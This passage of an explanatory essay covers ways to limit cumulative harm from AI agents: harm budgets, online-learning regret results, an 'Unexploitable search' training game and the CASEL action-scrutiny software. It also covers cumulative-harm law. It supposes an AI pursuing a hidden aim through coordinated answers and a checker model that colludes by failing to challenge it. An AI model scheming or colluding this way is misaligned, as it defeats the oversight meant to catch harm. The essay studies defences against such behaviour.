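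Developers could still set a valid harm budget by counting each action as the most harm it could add in any state. Full marginal losses sum to the total harm, so the actual harm could never exceed the counted harm. But the counted harm may be far too high. In the two-test example, each test would count as 10 units because either fault might come second, although both together cause only 10. For the catastrophe with 100 preconditions, the counted harm would be 100 times the actual harm. Developers can safely use a lower figure for an action only if they know which earlier actions matter and keep track of them.

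Simple budgets suit some harms, such as refunds to different customers, which add up exactly. A company that lets its agent refund $20 at a time can also stop all refunds once they reach $10,000 in a day. That limit holds however many copies of the agent are running, as long as their refunds count toward the same total.

### Online learning when the cost is not a sum

A budget can stop a system but does not train it to do less harm. Regret theory can help with that, even for some cost functions that are not sums. *Online Learning for Global Cost Functions* (Even-Dar, Kleinberg et al., 2009) studies a learner that divides work among several machines before finding out how long the work takes on each. The cost function is the makespan, the total time on the busiest machine.

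Suppose every job takes two hours on machine A and one hour on machine B. A learner that minimised total machine time would send all of 300 jobs to B and finish after 300 hours. If it instead sent 100 jobs to A and 200 to B, both machines would finish after 200 hours, but total machine time would rise to 400 hours. Similarly, a developer might care most about the worst-affected group of users and accept slightly more total harm to avoid concentrating it on one group.

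Even-Dar and colleagues prove that average regret, measured against the best fixed division of the work, can tend to zero at a rate of √(*n*/T), where *n* is now the number of machines and T the number of rounds. The result requires the cost to be convex, without sudden jumps when the load changes slightly. The lowest cost that any fixed division could achieve must also be a concave function of the loads, meaning its graph curves the opposite way. They give a simple, efficient algorithm for the makespan, and *Improved algorithms for online load balancing* extends the approach to other ways of combining the loads.

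They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this for a wide class of concave costs. One example is (√a + √b)², where a and b are the amounts of damage at two sites. Fifty units of damage at one site count as a harm of 50, but 50 at each site count as 200 rather than 100, so the harm is superadditive. The best fixed choice puts all the damage at one site, but the learner must choose a site before it knows which is better. If it switches halfway, the total harm is greater than if the same amount of damage had all been at one site.

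| Cost | 50 units at one site | 50 units at each site | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total damage | 50 | 100 | Can tend to zero |
| Damage at the worst-hit site | 50 | 50 | Can tend to zero |
| (√a + √b)² | 50 | 200 | Does not tend to zero in the worst case |
| 1,000 if total damage reaches 80, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Outside the theorem, because the cost jumps |

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning: Beyond Regret*, consider a much wider range of problems. Their cost can be any function of the whole sequence of payoffs, and they ask when the worst-case gap between the learner and its standard of comparison tends to zero. They show that the gap is small if three things hold:

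- random payoffs settle close enough to their expected values;
- a player who knew what was coming could do well;
- the set of alternatives used for comparison is not so rich that some alternative would look good against any random noise.

Blackwell's approachability, a result from game theory, concerns a learner that receives several kinds of payoff at once and tries to steer their averages into a target region. A developer could use this to keep the average rates of privacy breaches, financial losses and false statements below separate limits. Whenever the averages leave the region, the learner chooses an action that it expects to move them back toward it. For a convex region, this works if the learner has, for every mixture of situations the world could produce, a response whose expected payoff lies inside the region.

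Neither paper solves the problem of superadditive harm. Rakhlin and colleagues can bound two of their three quantities only by assuming that the cost function is subadditive. The method in their proofs may also take too much computation to use. A catastrophe can go unnoticed in an average as easily in this framework as in ordinary online learning.

### Unexploitable search

Regret bounds also depend on a reward that captures the harm, and a reward that scores each answer separately can miss a hidden aim that the AI pursues across many answers. *Unexploitable search* proposes blocking such an aim by making the AI choose at random among equally good answers, so that it cannot coordinate them.

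Suppose each of ten questions has eight equally good answers, and a hidden aim succeeds only if the AI gives a particular answer to each question. An AI that is free to choose can always give those answers. If it chooses at random, its chance of giving all ten is about one in a billion.

Simply rewarding variety would not be enough, because an AI could vary trivial details, such as the names of variables in a program, and still pursue its aim. The proposal instead trains two players, Alice and Bob, against each other:

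1. Bob chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil" and hides it from Alice.
2. Alice answers the question.
3. If Bob's rule does not label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer with a similar score that his rule accepts.

If Alice favours one answer, Bob can choose a rule against it and then offer one of the others. With unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose uniformly at random among the high-scoring answers. The proposal relies on the symmetric solutions assumption that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score. This would be true if bad answers were good answers with a flaw that someone could remove without changing the score much. Under this assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are good.

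Bob's rules could come from short written prompts to make training practical. Few short prompts would describe pointless changes to variable names, so the players would spend less effort on differences that don't matter. This works only if short prompts can describe every kind of harmful answer. Bob might also share Alice's hidden aim and deliberately fail to challenge her.

One commenter objected that the game could make a good AI worse. If Bob has a rule that recognises evil answers, he can probably also use the opposite rule. If Alice always gave good answers, he would label them evil, and training would push her to give bad ones about half the time.

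One of the researchers behind the proposal replied that most high-scoring answers are likely to be harmless, so a random choice among them would rarely be harmful. The researcher added that most of Bob's rules would concern matters unrelated to safety. The commenter answered that this reasoning relies on the ideal randomness that the short prompts were meant to replace. The researcher agreed that the restricted game was significantly different, and doubted that it could make harmful answers rare enough for high-stakes tasks. The more modest goal was to stop many answers from serving the same hidden aim.

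The value of the method therefore depends on how errors combine, because randomness protects against harm that requires coordinated errors but does little against harm that only requires many errors. If an AI gives bad answers half the time and an aim needs ten bad answers in a row, the chance of success is about 1 in 1,000. But if any 30 bad answers out of 100 are enough to misdirect a project, the same AI is almost certain to do it by accident.

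The commenter preferred to penalise an AI for actions that a human continuing the same work would be very unlikely to take. This directly discourages strange behaviour, but it needs a steady supply of human examples and could limit the AI once it becomes more capable than the people it imitates. The researcher behind the game suggested testing it on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, to see whether the flaws return to their normal rate. Neither reported a comparison of the two methods.

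### Scoring each action by its expected harm

Developers can also keep a running total at the point where an agent acts. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that sits between an agent and its tools and determines how much scrutiny each action needs. The software estimates the chance that the action is wrong and the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies them. It then picks the response with the lowest sum of remaining expected harm, computing cost and demands on people's time.

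For example, suppose a search and an irreversible payment each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The search has a consequence of 0.05 and the payment has one of 0.9, so their expected harms are 0.01 and 0.18. With plausible penalties for checking, the search goes ahead because checking it would carry a penalty of about 0.02. For the payment, an automatic check lowers the sum of expected harm and penalty to about 0.10, and human approval lowers it to about 0.06, so the software asks a person to approve it.

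Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in simulated runs of 20 actions. Seriously harmful errors occurred in 7.0% of runs with CASEL, compared with 14.8% when the same computing effort went to checking the actions most likely to be wrong, whatever their consequences. A simpler method that ranked actions by expected harm did slightly better (5.8%) but sent 45% more actions to people for approval. These figures depend on assumptions about how well each check works, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested the system on real agents.

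An optional ledger adds up the expected harm of actions that go ahead without a check and requires more scrutiny once the total reaches a budget. If each entry is at least as large as the action's true expected harm given the history, expected harm from these actions cannot exceed the budget. But in the simulation, entries were too low for 54% of unchecked actions. The ledger also raised the share of seriously harmful runs to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Once the budget ran out, the software focused on late actions that carried little risk.

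The simulation is useful evidence against budgets when harm is additive, but it leaves out the cases where a budget might be most valuable. The consequence of an error did not depend on earlier errors, so late actions were no more dangerous than early ones. If harm has a threshold, extra scrutiny late in a run could be necessary.

CASEL's consequence score is a fixed severity for the tool multiplied by a factor that may depend on the history. In the example of two faulty safety tests, that factor could be small for the first test and large for the second. But the fixed severity would have to be above zero, even though a single faulty test does no damage, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

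The software must also account for the chance that the first test is faulty. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of a fault, and two faults together cause 10 units of harm. If the faults are independent, a fault in the second test causes 0.1 units of harm on average, so the second test's expected harm is 0.001 units. But the same agent wrote both tests. If a fault in the second means a 50% chance of a fault in the first, those figures rise to 5 units and 0.05 units. An estimate that ignored this correlation would be 50 times too low, even with a complete record of what the agent had done.

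### Cumulative harm in law

Lawmakers face the same choice of whether to judge an action alone or in light of what has already happened. In 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act that required US federal agencies to consider a project's cumulative effects, meaning its effects combined with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. For example, if nine wells had already lowered a river, officials reviewing a tenth had to consider its effect on the depleted river.

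That requirement is now much weaker. The Council dropped its definition of cumulative effects in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew all of its regulations under the Act in 2025. The Act still requires agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of a proposed project. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to assess the extra oil drilling and refining the railway might encourage, because those were separate projects. The Court also told judges to give agencies wide discretion over the scope of their reviews.

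The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulation or deception, or by exploiting their vulnerabilities, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, this includes harm that accumulates over time. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. A regulator could still use this one to argue that a manipulative chatbot did significant harm over hundreds of conversations, even if no single reply did. The Act gives no method for adding up that harm, and the ban would not cover an assistant whose damage built up through ordinary mistakes.
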